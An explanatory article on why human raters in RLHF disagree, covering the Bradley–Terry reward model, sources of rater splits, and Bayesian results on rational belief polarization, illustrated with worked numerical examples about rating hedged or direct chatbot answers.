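# When disagreement among human feedback raters is rational rather than noise

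## What human raters do in AI training and why they split

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its output. A rater, usually a paid worker and sometimes called an annotator or labeler in research papers, reads a model's answers and scores them or picks the better of two. Training then pushes the model toward answers that raters would probably prefer. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and companies still use it to shape how their chatbots talk, advise and refuse.

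Raters shown the same question and the same two answers often pick different ones. Developers have mostly treated these disagreements as noise, meaning variation that carries no information about what a rater believes or values. Some of it surely is noise, and averaging it away gives a better estimate of what people want. But careful raters can also disagree because they hold opposed convictions, and then the average may describe a view that none of them holds.

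### From a comparison to a trained model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a process of comparing answers, fitting a model to the comparisons, and training a language model against the fitted model. The process starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. The language model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater marks which is better. The record of that choice is called a preference label. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

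Raters can often mark how strongly they prefer one answer over another. Lambert shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from early work at Anthropic that doesn't allow ties. But before training, developers commonly reduce these ratings to which answer won, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. Both answers may also be wrong, in which case the label records only which one the rater thought was less bad.

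Next, developers use the labels to train a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single score. In the last step, the original model generates answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. In this basic version, no rater reads these answers, so the raters' judgments affect the finished model only through the scores.

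By 2026 this loop had become one part of a larger process. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on tasks with "verifiable or rubric-graded rewards" as a standard stage of training. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as running a program against tests. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a judge, typically another AI model, uses to grade an answer.

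NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how all of these are used to train one model. A competitive-programming answer earns 1 if the compiled code gets full credit on the tests and 0 otherwise. An AI judge verifies answers in mathematics and science. For conversation, NVIDIA trains a separate "alignment teacher", mainly by RLHF. A reward model compares each of the teacher's answers with a fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4 and averages its scores across the items in a rubric. The training mix includes newly collected preference data. The final model then learns from several specialist teachers, including this one. The alignment teacher accounted for 20% of the prompts in the first round and 30% in the second.

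Human comparisons are therefore now used for questions that no program can settle. In those areas, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026), rubrics and pairwise preferences are the two dominant forms of supervision. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes rubrics as best suited to tasks that call for partial credit, or where quality depends on explanation, safety or teaching. Sensible people also disagree about these matters.

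Preference labels can determine what belongs in a rubric. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained a model to write a new rubric for each research question and found that human preference was the main training signal. The best version of the model agreed with the human choice in only about 65% of held-out comparisons. AI judges may also depend on human votes. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a reward model that reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring and ranking them. Its RLHF data include HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset, and votes from Arena, a public site where users compare anonymous models.

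Developers are drawn to AI feedback because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. Companies still buy human data, and many regard it as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI feedback has little noise and more bias. This is a sensible guide for budgeting, but it doesn't establish how much of the disagreement among human raters is noise.

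### How the standard formula handles a split

To turn choices into scores, developers normally rely on the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B. The probability that a judge prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 1 gives about 73%, and 2.2 gives about 90%.

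The formula assumes that each answer has one underlying strength, the same for every rater, and that people's choices are, in Lambert's words, "a noisy reflection of these underlying strengths". If so, when two raters disagree, at least one of them has made a random error. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF. It probably is for many pairs, where one answer is plainly better and an occasional vote for the other is a mistake.

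Suppose ten raters compare A with B and six choose A. Fitting the model means finding the score gap between A and B that makes these ten labels most probable. Let q be the predicted probability that a rater prefers A. The log-probability of the labels is 6 ln q + 4 ln(1 − q), which is greatest at q = 0.6. The gap that yields this probability is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41.

The same gap can describe two different groups. In one, all ten raters are unsure, and each would choose A about six times in ten if asked repeatedly. In the other, six raters are certain that A is better, four are certain that B is, and none would change their answer if asked again. Both groups produce six labels for A and four for B, so the calculated gap is 0.41 for both. Asking the same ten people again would distinguish the groups, because some of the unsure raters would change their answers, but datasets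 usually don't include a second round.

Preference data often doesn't show when raters disagreed. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper on disagreement in labelled data, that major public preference datasets either have one rater per item or merge several ratings into a single consensus label. Where individual ratings are kept, disagreement is common. Xu and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues on two such datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which more than 30% of examples contained disagreement and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Sorting disagreements by cause takes judgment, so the exact share is open to argument, but it would have to be far off for most of the disagreement to be error.

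### Five explanations of a split

Two raters can disagree about the same pair of answers for many different reasons. In a hypothetical example, a user asks a chatbot for the maximum daily dose of a common medicine. One answer states the figure directly. A more guarded answer describes the usual range, explains what can raise the risk, and refers the user to the package leaflet or a pharmacist. One rater prefers the direct answer and another prefers the guarded one.

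One of them may have made an error. Xu and colleagues count carelessness, misunderstood instructions and interface faults as errors, and note that better training, guidelines and design can reduce them. Here a rater might click the wrong button or miss a misplaced decimal point in the direct answer. This rater would want to change the label if shown the mistake.

Or the two raters may be picturing different users, since the prompt doesn't reveal who wrote it. One imagines an adult with a headache and a half-empty packet, and the other imagines a teenager in distress. Each is relying on a background hypothesis, an assumption about something outside the output that changes what the output means. Raters can also make such assumptions about how reliable the model is on medical facts. Better information could bring these two raters to agree, at least on this point, because they disagree about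 a question of fact.

Raters have a value difference when they would still disagree even if they agreed on all the facts. If both raters knew exactly what proportion of such askers would come to harm, one might still hold that adults have a right to a straight answer and that this is worth a small risk, while the other gave far more weight to preventing a poisoning than to everyone else's convenience. Statistics about users can't settle that disagreement, so whoever trains the model has to choose whose weighting counts or find some way to respect both.

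Instructions can cause a split. Raters asked to pick the more "helpful" answer have to decide what "helpful" means. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that RLHF labels may not reflect genuine preferences, give three possible readings: informative, emotionally supportive and actionable. The direct answer is more informative about the one thing the user asked for, while the guarded answer may be more supportive. Two raters could agree about the user and about what matters in life, and still choose differently because they read "helpful" differently. If the guidelines defined the word and one rater hadn't read the definition, that would be an error. If the guidelines left it open, both raters followed their instructions, and the guidelines need rewriting. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a consistency check won't catch this problem, because a rater who always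 takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be consistent.

Lastly, a rater may have no settled opinion but still choose an answer because the interface requires one. Survey researchers use the term non-attitude for an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. A constructed preference, by contrast, is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A rater who notices the word "maximum" may think of overdoses and choose the guarded answer, then on another day notice the brisk tone of the request and choose the direct one. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the two differently. A developer learns nothing about values from a non-attitude, but someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth learning from.

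More than one of these explanations can apply, even to a single rater. Someone with a firm view about autonomy may also have only a vague idea of who uses the product and their own interpretation of "helpful", and the label won't show how these combined. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pairwise comparison collapses every criterion into one verdict. Scoring each rubric item separately recovers some of the detail. It can show that two raters disagreed about safety and agreed about clarity, but not whether they disagreed about how likely the harm was or how bad it would be.

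### What it means for a split to be rational

Here, a judgment is rational when it follows from the rater's beliefs and values by the rules of probability and expected value. Lambert traces this idea to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised people to consider how probable a good or an evil was as well as how great. Frank Ramsey made it quantitative in *Truth and Probability*, published in 1931, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later proved a theorem giving the conditions under which a person's preferences can be written as expected values. Some of raters' judgments break those conditions. Lambert mentions preferences that are circular, drift over time, or change with how a screen displays the options. The theorem also concerns one agent at a time, so ten raters can each have a consistent scale without sharing the same one.

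The medicine question shows how two raters can both meet the standard and still disagree. Every number in what follows is made up for the purpose. Call an asker competent if he or she will use the figure safely, and suppose that both raters put the same values on the four possible outcomes:

| | Asker is competent | Asker is not competent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | +10 | −40 |
| Guarded answer | +4 | +2 |

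The direct answer helps a competent user a lot but is dangerous for anyone else. The guarded answer helps a competent user somewhat and others a little.

Let p be the probability that the asker is not competent. The direct answer has an expected value of 10(1 − p) − 40p = 10 − 50p, and the guarded answer has an expected value of 4(1 − p) + 2p = 4 − 2p. These are equal when 6 = 48p, or p = 0.125, so the direct answer is better only when p is below one in eight.

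The first rater worked for years at a pharmacy counter, where nearly everyone who asks this question has a sensible reason, and puts p at 0.05. The direct answer is then worth 7.5 and the guarded one 3.9. The second rater used to moderate a forum for teenagers and puts p at 0.25, which makes the direct answer worth −2.5 and the guarded one 3.5. The two raters choose opposite answers even though they share the same values, make no arithmetic errors, and each have a clear preference. Yet if theirs were the only two labels, the Bradley–Terry gap would be zero, the same as for two people tossing coins.

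None of this makes either rater correct. If the company that runs the chatbot found that 2% of the people who send this message are not competent to use the answer, the direct answer would be worth 9 and the guarded one 3.96. The former moderator would then have given the worse label, despite reasoning well from experience with a different group of people. If the true figure were 30%, the pharmacist would be wrong. Rationality here means choosing in line with one's beliefs and values, so a rater with a false belief can choose rationally and still be wrong. Nor does a correct label show that the rater was rational, since someone who clicks at random will be right about half the time.

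Another rater could agree with the pharmacist that p is 0.05 but still choose the guarded answer, as the moderator does, because they give more weight to harm. The first two raters score a direct answer to the wrong person at −40. If another rater scored it below −112, the guarded answer would come out ahead even at p = 0.05. The company would record the same label from this rater and the moderator. If evidence showed that only 2% of askers are at risk, the moderator would switch to the direct answer, but a rater who scored the harm at −300 would accept that evidence and still prefer the guarded answer.

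## When the same evidence should push two people in opposite directions

Before reading either answer, the pharmacist and the former moderator disagreed about who was asking. But an answer is also evidence about the model that wrote it, and the same cautious reply may raise one rater's opinion of the model and lower another's. In the extreme case, called belief polarization, two people with opposing beliefs both become more confident in them after seeing the same evidence.

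Many psychologists took belief polarization as a sure sign of bad reasoning. Discussing a famous study of it, Ross and Anderson (1982) called the behaviour contrary to "any normative strategy imaginable" for using new evidence. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) quotes this remark and shows that it is too strong, because under some conditions the rules of probability require two people's beliefs to move apart when they see the same evidence.

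### What sets the direction

Bayes' rule gives the change that a piece of evidence should make to a degree of belief. It is easiest to follow in odds. If H is a claim and D is the evidence, then

P(H | D) / P(not H | D) = [P(D | H) / P(D | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)].

The last term is the prior odds, the odds a person gave the claim before seeing the evidence, and the left-hand side is the posterior odds, the odds afterwards. The term in square brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises belief in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged. The prior affects how strongly a person believes the claim afterwards, but only the likelihood ratio determines whether that belief rises or falls.

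Suppose two doctors disagree about whether a patient has Disease 1 or Disease 2. In numbers that Jern and colleagues use, one doctor gives Disease 1 a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.4. They then see a test result that has a probability of 0.9 under Disease 1 and 0.1 under Disease 2. The likelihood ratio is 9 for both doctors, so the first goes from 0.6 to about 0.93 and the second from 0.4 to about 0.86. Both now favor Disease 1. As long as they accepted the same probabilities for the test result, it could not have moved them in opposite directions, whatever those probabilities were.

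For the same evidence to move two people in opposite directions, one must have a likelihood ratio above 1 and the other a ratio below 1. Jern and colleagues illustrate this with two passers-by, Alice and Bob, who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white has the stronger position. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she takes the board as evidence that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is better. They agree about what a strong position looks like and both reason correctly, but one of them is wrong about who is playing which colour.

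### When background beliefs can reverse the evidence

People who disagree about how the evidence came about will draw different conclusions from it. Jern and colleagues ask the harder question of whether the same evidence can move two people's beliefs apart even if they agree on how everything in the situation is connected, and how strongly.

The analysis uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which each variable is a point and an arrow from one point to another means that the second depends on the first. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. A variable with no arrows coming in is a root. The two people must share the same diagram and the same tables for every variable except the roots, and may differ only in their prior beliefs about the roots.

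In the simplest network, a single arrow runs from the claim to the evidence, as with the doctors above. Jern and colleagues add a third variable, V, in each of the seven ways that connect all three variables with no arrow leading out of the evidence. The eight networks fall into two families.

In the first family, which has five members including the simplest, every path from a root to the evidence runs through the claim. The same evidence cannot move two people in opposite directions here. The two people differ only in their beliefs about the roots, and those beliefs affect the probability of the evidence only through the claim. They therefore agree on how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, and on how probable it is if the claim is false. This gives them the same likelihood ratio, which determines the direction in which they move.

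In the second family, at least one path bypasses the claim. The probability of the evidence, given the claim, is then an average over the possible values of V:

P(D | H) = Σ P(D | H, V = v) × P(V = v | H), summed over every value v.

The two people agree on the first factor in each term but can disagree on the second, which depends on their background beliefs. This disagreement is enough to put one person's likelihood ratio above 1 and the other's below it.

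The second family has three members. In one of them, V is a separate cause of the evidence, like the colours in the chess game. *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, an earlier version of the same work by Jern, Chang and Kemp, gives the example of a recommendation letter that is positive but not enthusiastic. Alice has read few such letters and takes it as a strong endorsement. Bob has read many and suspects that the writer has misgivings. *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, by Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, describes a study that supports the use of vaccines. One would expect such a study if vaccines are safe and scientists are honest, but also if vaccines are unsafe and scientists manipulate their data.

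In another case, a third factor, V, affects both the claim and how the claim shows up in the evidence. For example, a suspect gives the police an alibi. A newcomer to the case takes it as a sign of innocence, while the detective, who already has circumstantial evidence of guilt, notices a detail in it that only the culprit would know.

In the remaining member, V causes both the claim and the evidence, and there is no direct arrow between them. Suppose that two Republicans, Rogers and Rudolph, and two Democrats, Davis and Daly, are standing for election. One poll puts Rogers ahead and another puts Daly ahead. Each poll names the true winner with probability 0.7 and each of the other candidates with probability 0.1. Alice gives Rogers 0.6, Rudolph 0.2 and the two Democrats 0.1 each, so her probability of a Republican win is 0.80. The polls can't both be right, and Alice has good reason to think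 that the Daly poll is wrong. Bayes' rule raises her probability of a Republican win to about 0.85, while Bob, whose beliefs mirror hers, goes from 0.20 to about 0.15. Alice uses her prior belief to discount the Daly poll, then uses the remaining evidence to strengthen that same belief. Bayes' rule requires this, even though it looks like cheating. If she ignored the Daly poll altogether, she would be far too confident.

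Convergence, like divergence, can happen only in the second family of networks, because in the first everyone who moves at all moves the same way. This also counts against the view, held by some psychologists, that divergence is always irrational but that people who see mixed evidence may reasonably move toward each other. Anyone who defends convergence as the sensible response to some evidence has to assume a network in which divergence would also be sensible for people with other priors.

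Jern and colleagues extend part of this to networks of any size. Two people can't move in opposite directions if their background beliefs bear on the evidence only through the claim, or if neither can learn anything about the claim from the evidence. They conjecture, but don't prove, that every other network allows opposite movements for some choice of probabilities.

### How often it happens in random networks

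A proof that the same evidence can push two people in opposite directions might depend on unusual probabilities, so Jern and colleagues filled in the tables of the three second-family networks at random. In each trial they drew one set of conditional probabilities for both simulated people to share, gave each person separate random priors on the roots, and showed both the same evidence. They then checked whether the stronger belief had risen while the weaker one had fallen. They ran six simulations of 20,000 trials each. In three, the random probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, and in the other three they were spread evenly.

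| How V enters the network | Divergence, probabilities near 0 or 1 | Divergence, probabilities spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cause of the evidence | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| Common cause of claim and evidence (V has four values) | 11.7% | 10.0% |
| Affects the claim and how it shows in the evidence | 6.4% | 8.0% |

The earlier paper proves that convergence is exactly as common as divergence, so the two people moved in opposite directions about twice as often as the table shows. It also reports that opposite movements never occur when the common cause has only two possible values. They can occur in the election example because it has four candidates.

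So divergence doesn't depend on carefully chosen numbers. But the percentages are a poor guide to how often it happens to real people. Jern and colleagues counted any change in belief larger than one part in 100,000, which no rater would notice. They also counted pairs in which both people began on the same side of the question, as when one goes from 0.7 to 0.8 and the other from 0.6 to 0.5, which most people wouldn't call polarization. Most importantly, everyday problems aren't drawn at random from a space of probability tables. They suggest collecting a large database of networks that describe ordinary reasoning and counting how many lead to divergence, but they didn't do this, so the real frequency remains open. The simulation also doesn't show that people reason this way, and many participants in their own experiment did not.

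### Why one scale is not enough

The doctors' claim had only two possible values, but raters more often think in degrees, such as how reliable a model is. *Polarization and Ambiguity* (Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff, 2011) proves that the restriction on the doctors also applies to a scale with any finite number of steps.

Under a strict definition of polarization, the person with the higher belief moves higher and the person with the lower belief moves lower. One belief is higher than another if it puts at least as much probability above every cut-off on the scale, which economists call first-order stochastic dominance. Baliga and colleagues use this definition and assume that both people use Bayes' rule, regard the same values as possible, and agree on how probable the evidence is at each value. Under these assumptions, polarization cannot occur.

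The proof starts from the ends of the scale. Bayes' rule multiplies a person's probability for any value by the likelihood of the evidence at that value, divided by that person's average likelihood over the whole scale. If the lower person moves lower, their probability for the bottom value can't have fallen and their probability for the top value can't have risen, so the evidence must be at least as likely at the bottom as at the top. If the higher person moves higher, the evidence must be at least as likely at the top as at the bottom. Since both people use the same likelihoods, the likelihoods at the top and bottom must be equal, and neither person's belief has changed at either end. Repeating the argument for each next value up shows that neither person's beliefs have changed at all.

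This strong result has two limits that matter for ratings. First, two people's average beliefs can move further apart on a single scale even when their beliefs don't polarize in the strict sense. Baliga and colleagues make this point about examples that other economists had offered as cases of polarization. A study that recorded only each person's best guess could therefore show divergence even where the theorem rules out strict polarization.

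The same evidence can also push two people in opposite directions because of the question they are asked. *Apparent Bias* (Benoît and Dubra, 2019) gives an example in which the safety of nuclear power has four levels and an experimenter asks only whether it is "safe", meaning level 3 or 4. One person gives the levels probabilities of 1/8, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and the other gives them 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. Their probabilities for "safe" are therefore 3/8 and 5/8. After both see the same piece of evidence, these become 1/3 and 2/3, so the two have polarized. Evidence that ruled out levels 1 and 4 would have this effect. Both people learned the same thing about the four levels, but it moved their answers to the yes-or-no question in opposite directions. A rater who has to reduce a graded opinion to "better" or "worse" is in much the same position.

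The more general way for the same evidence to push two people in opposite directions is for the evidence to depend on a second unknown. Baliga and colleagues assume that people agree on how likely the evidence is for each value of a single unknown. With a second unknown, two people can agree on how likely the evidence is for each combination of values and still disagree on how likely it is given the first unknown alone, because they average over the second with different weights.

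Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, shows that the same evidence can push two people in opposite directions on two issues at once. Two people are unsure whether liberal or conservative policies are best on the economy and on immigration. The first person gives a probability of 3/8 to liberal policies on both, 1/8 to conservative policies on both, and 1/4 to each of the two mixed packages, which makes 5/8 for the liberal side on each issue. The second person swaps the 3/8 and the 1/8, which makes 3/8 for the liberal side on each issue. Both then learn that the mixed packages are wrong, but learn nothing about which of the other two is right. The first person is left with 3/8 against 1/8, so their probability for the liberal side rises from 5/8 to 3/4 on each issue. The second person's falls from 3/8 to 1/4.

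Earlier work had suggested that people could diverge on the main question only if they were uncertain about some side issue. In Danenberg's example, the two people diverge on both issues, and neither is a side issue. But they have both doubled the probability they give to the all-liberal package and to the all-conservative one, so in that respect they haven't diverged. Danenberg proves that some agreement of this sort always remains. If we compare beliefs about whole packages, using the multidimensional form of the ordering that Baliga and colleagues use, no single piece of evidence can make two people polarize.

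### Equivocal and unbalanced evidence

These results leave open which kinds of evidence can split a pair of people. Benoît and Dubra give a complete answer for the smallest interesting case, with a proposition that is true or false and an "ancillary matter" that is high or low. The ancillary matter has no bearing on the proposition by itself, but it affects what the evidence means. A rater's background hypothesis can play the same part. Let the probabilities of the evidence in the four possible situations be

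| | Proposition true | Proposition false |
|---|---|---|
| Ancillary matter high | p | q |
| Ancillary matter low | r | t |

The evidence is equivocal if it supports the proposition in one row and counts against it in the other, that is, if either p > q and r < t, or p < q and r > t. It is unbalanced if both entries in one row are larger than both entries in the other. Unbalanced evidence points clearly to one state of the ancillary matter, whether or not the proposition is true.

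Their first theorem is that a common piece of evidence can polarize some pair of people if and only if it is equivocal or unbalanced. A pair polarizes, in their definition, when the person whose belief in the proposition was at least as high as the other's goes up and the other goes down. To see why the theorem holds, let a, b, c and d be a person's prior probabilities for the cells containing p, q, r and t. Some algebra shows that this person's belief in the proposition rises exactly when

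ab(p − q) + ad(p − t) + bc(r − q) + cd(r − t) > 0.

Each bracket compares the evidence in one "true" cell with the evidence in one "false" cell. Only the weights in front of the brackets vary from person to person. If no bracket is negative, nobody's belief can fall. Two people can move in opposite directions only if some brackets are positive and others negative, and that happens only with equivocal or unbalanced evidence.

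Benoît and Dubra illustrate both kinds with the death penalty. The proposition is that it deters murder. They suppose that without it, the murder rate would rise in one in ten jurisdictions and fall in the rest. If the penalty is a deterrent, it turns one in ten would-be rises into a fall. The ancillary matter is why jurisdictions adopt it. If they adopt it because they face rising murder rates, eight in ten of them would have seen an increase without it. If they adopt it for political reasons unrelated to murder, only the usual one in ten would have.

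A study looks at two jurisdictions that adopted the death penalty and finds that murder went up in one and down in the other. Someone who thinks that places adopt the penalty because murder is rising would have expected a worse result, so for them this is evidence that it deters murder. Someone who thinks that places adopt it for political reasons would have expected a better result, so for them it is evidence against deterrence. In this example, if rising murder drives adoption, the chance of the mixed result is about 0.40 if the penalty deters murder and 0.32 if it doesn't. If politics drives adoption, the chances are about 0.16 and 0.18.

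Two people, A and B, both start with a 50% belief in deterrence. They differ only in that A gives the rising-murder explanation a 17.1% chance and B gives it 1.3%. After the first mixed study, A's belief in deterrence is 50.1% and B's is 47.9%. After a second study with the same mixed result, A's is 53.0% and B's is 46.2%. The shifts are small, but the example assumes very little, since A and B began with the same opinion on the death penalty and neither thought the rising-murder explanation likely.

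Unbalanced evidence works less directly. Suppose the second study had instead found an increase in both jurisdictions. That counts against deterrence whatever the reason for adoption, so the evidence isn't equivocal. But two increases are also far more probable if places adopt the penalty because murder is rising. After the first study, A thought deterrence more likely than not if that explanation was right. The second study raises A's belief in the explanation from about 30% to about 96%, which for A supports deterrence slightly more than the increases count against it. A's belief in deterrence goes from 50.1% to 50.2%, while B's goes from 47.9% to 47.7%. It's hard to imagine anyone noticing shifts this small, and equivocal evidence seems much more important for ratings.

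### A hedged answer

A made-up example shows how equivocal evidence could split two raters. They are judging a model whose reliability they don't know, and it gives an answer full of hedges like "it depends" and "you may want to check". The claim is that the model is reliable, and the ancillary matter is whether hedging signals care or ignorance. If it signals care, a reliable model hedges with probability 0.6 and an unreliable one with probability 0.2. If it signals ignorance, the two probabilities are swapped.

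Rater A thinks the model is probably reliable, with a prior of 0.6, and is 80% sure that hedging signals care. Perhaps A has worked with good doctors, who qualify nearly everything. Rater B has a prior of 0.4 and is only 20% sure that hedging signals care, after years of marking essays by students who hedged whenever they hadn't done the reading. Each rater treats the two questions as independent. For A, the probability of a hedged answer is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52 from a reliable model and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28 from an unreliable one. For B, the probabilities are 0.28 and 0.52 respectively.

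| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior belief that the model is reliable | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Belief that hedging signals care | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Chance of a hedged answer from a reliable model | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Chance of a hedged answer from an unreliable model | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.86 | 0.54 |
| Belief after a hedged answer | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Belief after a plain answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |

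A's odds rise from 1.5 to about 2.79, a probability of about 0.74, and B's probability falls to about 0.26. Both read the same words and accept the same four conditional probabilities, yet the gap between their probabilities has grown from 0.20 to almost 0.48.

They have also moved apart on what hedging signals. A's belief that it signals care rises from 0.80 to 0.83, and B's falls from 0.20 to 0.17. As with the two policy issues, this happens because the hedged answer favours two combinations: a reliable model whose hedging signals care, and an unreliable one whose hedging signals ignorance. Both raters increase their belief in each combination by the same proportion, about 42%, but they started with very different amounts of belief in each.

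A rater's prior on reliability doesn't affect the direction of the update here. Raters who are more than 50% sure that hedging signals care will raise their estimate of the model's reliability, those who are less than 50% sure will lower it, and those at exactly 50% will leave it unchanged. A third rater with A's prior of 0.6 and B's view of hedging would fall to about 0.45, while a fourth with B's prior and A's view of hedging would rise to about 0.55. The third rater starts above the fourth and ends below, so one pair like A and B doesn't show that a whole group of raters would polarize. If all four were certain that hedging signals care, they would all move up, A to 0.82 and B to 0.67.

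The last row of the table helps distinguish rational divergence from stubbornness. A plain answer would have brought both raters to 0.50. Under Bayes' rule, rater A can gain confidence from a hedged answer only if A would have lost confidence after a plain one. Jern and colleagues call the pattern that breaks this rule "inevitable belief reinforcement", in which a person becomes surer of the same thing whatever the evidence. Their example is a gambler who grows more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red whether it lands on red, black or green. No background beliefs can make this rational. Rater A would be making the same mistake by thinking better of the model whether its answer was hedged or plain.

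The argument also assumes that both raters read the whole answer. Vaccari (2024), in *Belief patterns with information processing*, describes how people can diverge without disagreeing about what any evidence means, because careful reading takes effort. Two people start by giving a claim probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The first part of a message takes no effort to read and weakly supports the claim. The second part takes effort and is more informative. The first person, now at about 0.78, has little to gain from reading on and stops. The second, at about 0.39, is uncertain enough for reading on to be worth the effort, finds that the rest counts against the claim, and drops to about 0.14. A rater who skims a long answer because the opening confirmed a good impression may likewise be using their time sensibly. But the two raters have then judged different evidence, and no one can tell this from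 the label.

The theorems don't apply directly to preference labels. Raters mostly judge answers and are rarely asked whether the model is reliable, so their beliefs about reliability can affect the verdict only indirectly, for example by making them more willing to trust a figure they can't check. The theorems also concern changes in belief, but raters usually give a single verdict, with no record of what they thought beforehand. If A approves the hedged answer and B rejects it, reading it may have moved their beliefs apart, from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.74 and 0.26. They may equally have learned nothing from it and voted on their priors, which were already on opposite sides of 0.5.

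## Why whole groups split, and whether more evidence or discussion should reunite them

Of the two imaginary raters who thought the model was probably reliable, one thought better of it after reading the hedged answer and the other thought worse of it. The two doubters split the same way. Some pairs of raters moved apart and others moved together, so the gap between believers and doubters hardly changed and the four didn't form two camps. To explain a divided group, we also need to know why the people who already like the model are the ones who read hedging as care.

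Benoît and Dubra call this wider pattern population polarization, where people who initially believe a claim more strongly are more likely to become more confident in it after seeing the same evidence as everyone else. The polarization is complete if everyone above some level of belief moves up and everyone below it moves down. Many psychologists attribute the pattern to bias, arguing that people settle the background question in whatever way protects their existing view. Benoît and Dubra show that it can also arise without bias, because earlier evidence may have sorted people into camps.

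### How earlier evidence sorts people

In their death-penalty example, everyone starts out equally confident that the penalty deters murder. The first mixed study raises that confidence among people who find it fairly plausible that places adopt the penalty because murder is rising, and lowers it among the rest. The people more confident in deterrence are now also the ones who find the rising-murder explanation more plausible. A second mixed study then raises confidence in deterrence for everyone who gives it a probability above 48.5% and lowers it for everyone below that.

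In their second example, a proposition is equally likely to be true or false, and an ancillary matter is equally likely to be high or low. Each person gets one hint about the ancillary matter and another about the proposition, and each hint is right two times in three. Everyone then sees the same piece of equivocal evidence, which favours the proposition by two to one if the ancillary matter is high and counts against the proposition by two to one if the ancillary matter is low.

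| Hint about the ancillary matter | Hint about the proposition | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | True | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| High | False | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Low | True | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Low | False | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Someone from the top row and someone from the bottom row polarize. But if the ancillary matter really is high, two thirds of the believers and two thirds of the doubters got the "high" hint, so two thirds of each camp revise upwards. What people thought beforehand doesn't affect which way they move.

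The examples differ in how people formed their first opinions. In the death-penalty case, the earlier study and the new one depended on the same background question. In the second example, the hint about the proposition meant the same thing whether the ancillary matter was high or low. Benoît and Dubra express this difference using the probabilities p, q, r and t from their table. The chances of the evidence are p and q when the ancillary matter is high, and r and t when it is low. Two pieces of evidence are similar if pt − qr has the same sign for both. A positive value means the evidence favours the proposition more strongly when the ancillary matter is high. For the hint in the second example, pt − qr is zero.

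They prove that when everyone has seen the same earlier evidence, a new piece of evidence polarizes the population completely if and only if it is equivocal and similar to the earlier evidence. (The theorem doesn't cover new evidence that is neutral in either row of the table.) Unbalanced evidence can split two people, but it never splits a whole population. For example, after a second study that finds murder up in both places, people whose belief in deterrence is above 51% or below 47% all lower it.

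The same thing can happen to raters. Suppose they all start with a 0.5 probability that a model is reliable, but half are 80% sure that hedging signals care and the other half are only 20% sure. With the probabilities used earlier for hedged answers, one such answer moves the first half to 0.65 and the second half to 0.35, and another moves them to 0.74 and 0.26. A researcher who started recording after the first answer would see each group become more convinced of its existing view, and might well suspect bias. Now suppose the raters had instead reached 0.65 and 0.35 by checking the model's arithmetic, and both views of hedging were equally common in each group. A hedged answer would then raise the estimates of half of each group and lower those of the other half.

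### What this predicts for ratings

To test the theory, a company would have to ask raters how reliable they think a model is, show them all the same answer, and ask again. Ordinary preference labels don't record what raters believed about the model's reliability before and after seeing an answer.

The most distinctive prediction is that unfamiliar evidence won't split a group along its existing lines. Benoît and Dubra imagine people who formed their views on nuclear deterrence from reports of false alarms, depending on whether they gave more weight to the failure or to the safeguard that caught it. These people then read that experiments show humans weigh risks sensibly, while brain research shows humans act unpredictably under extreme threat. Their reactions will depend on which kind of research they trust, which has little to do with their views on safeguards. A similar case in rating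 data might be a model that starts citing web pages, when its raters have only seen it give hedged answers in conversation. Some raters will take the citations as a sign that the model checked its claims and others as decoration, but their earlier opinion of the model shouldn't predict which, so a plot of the share who revise upwards against earlier belief would be flat.

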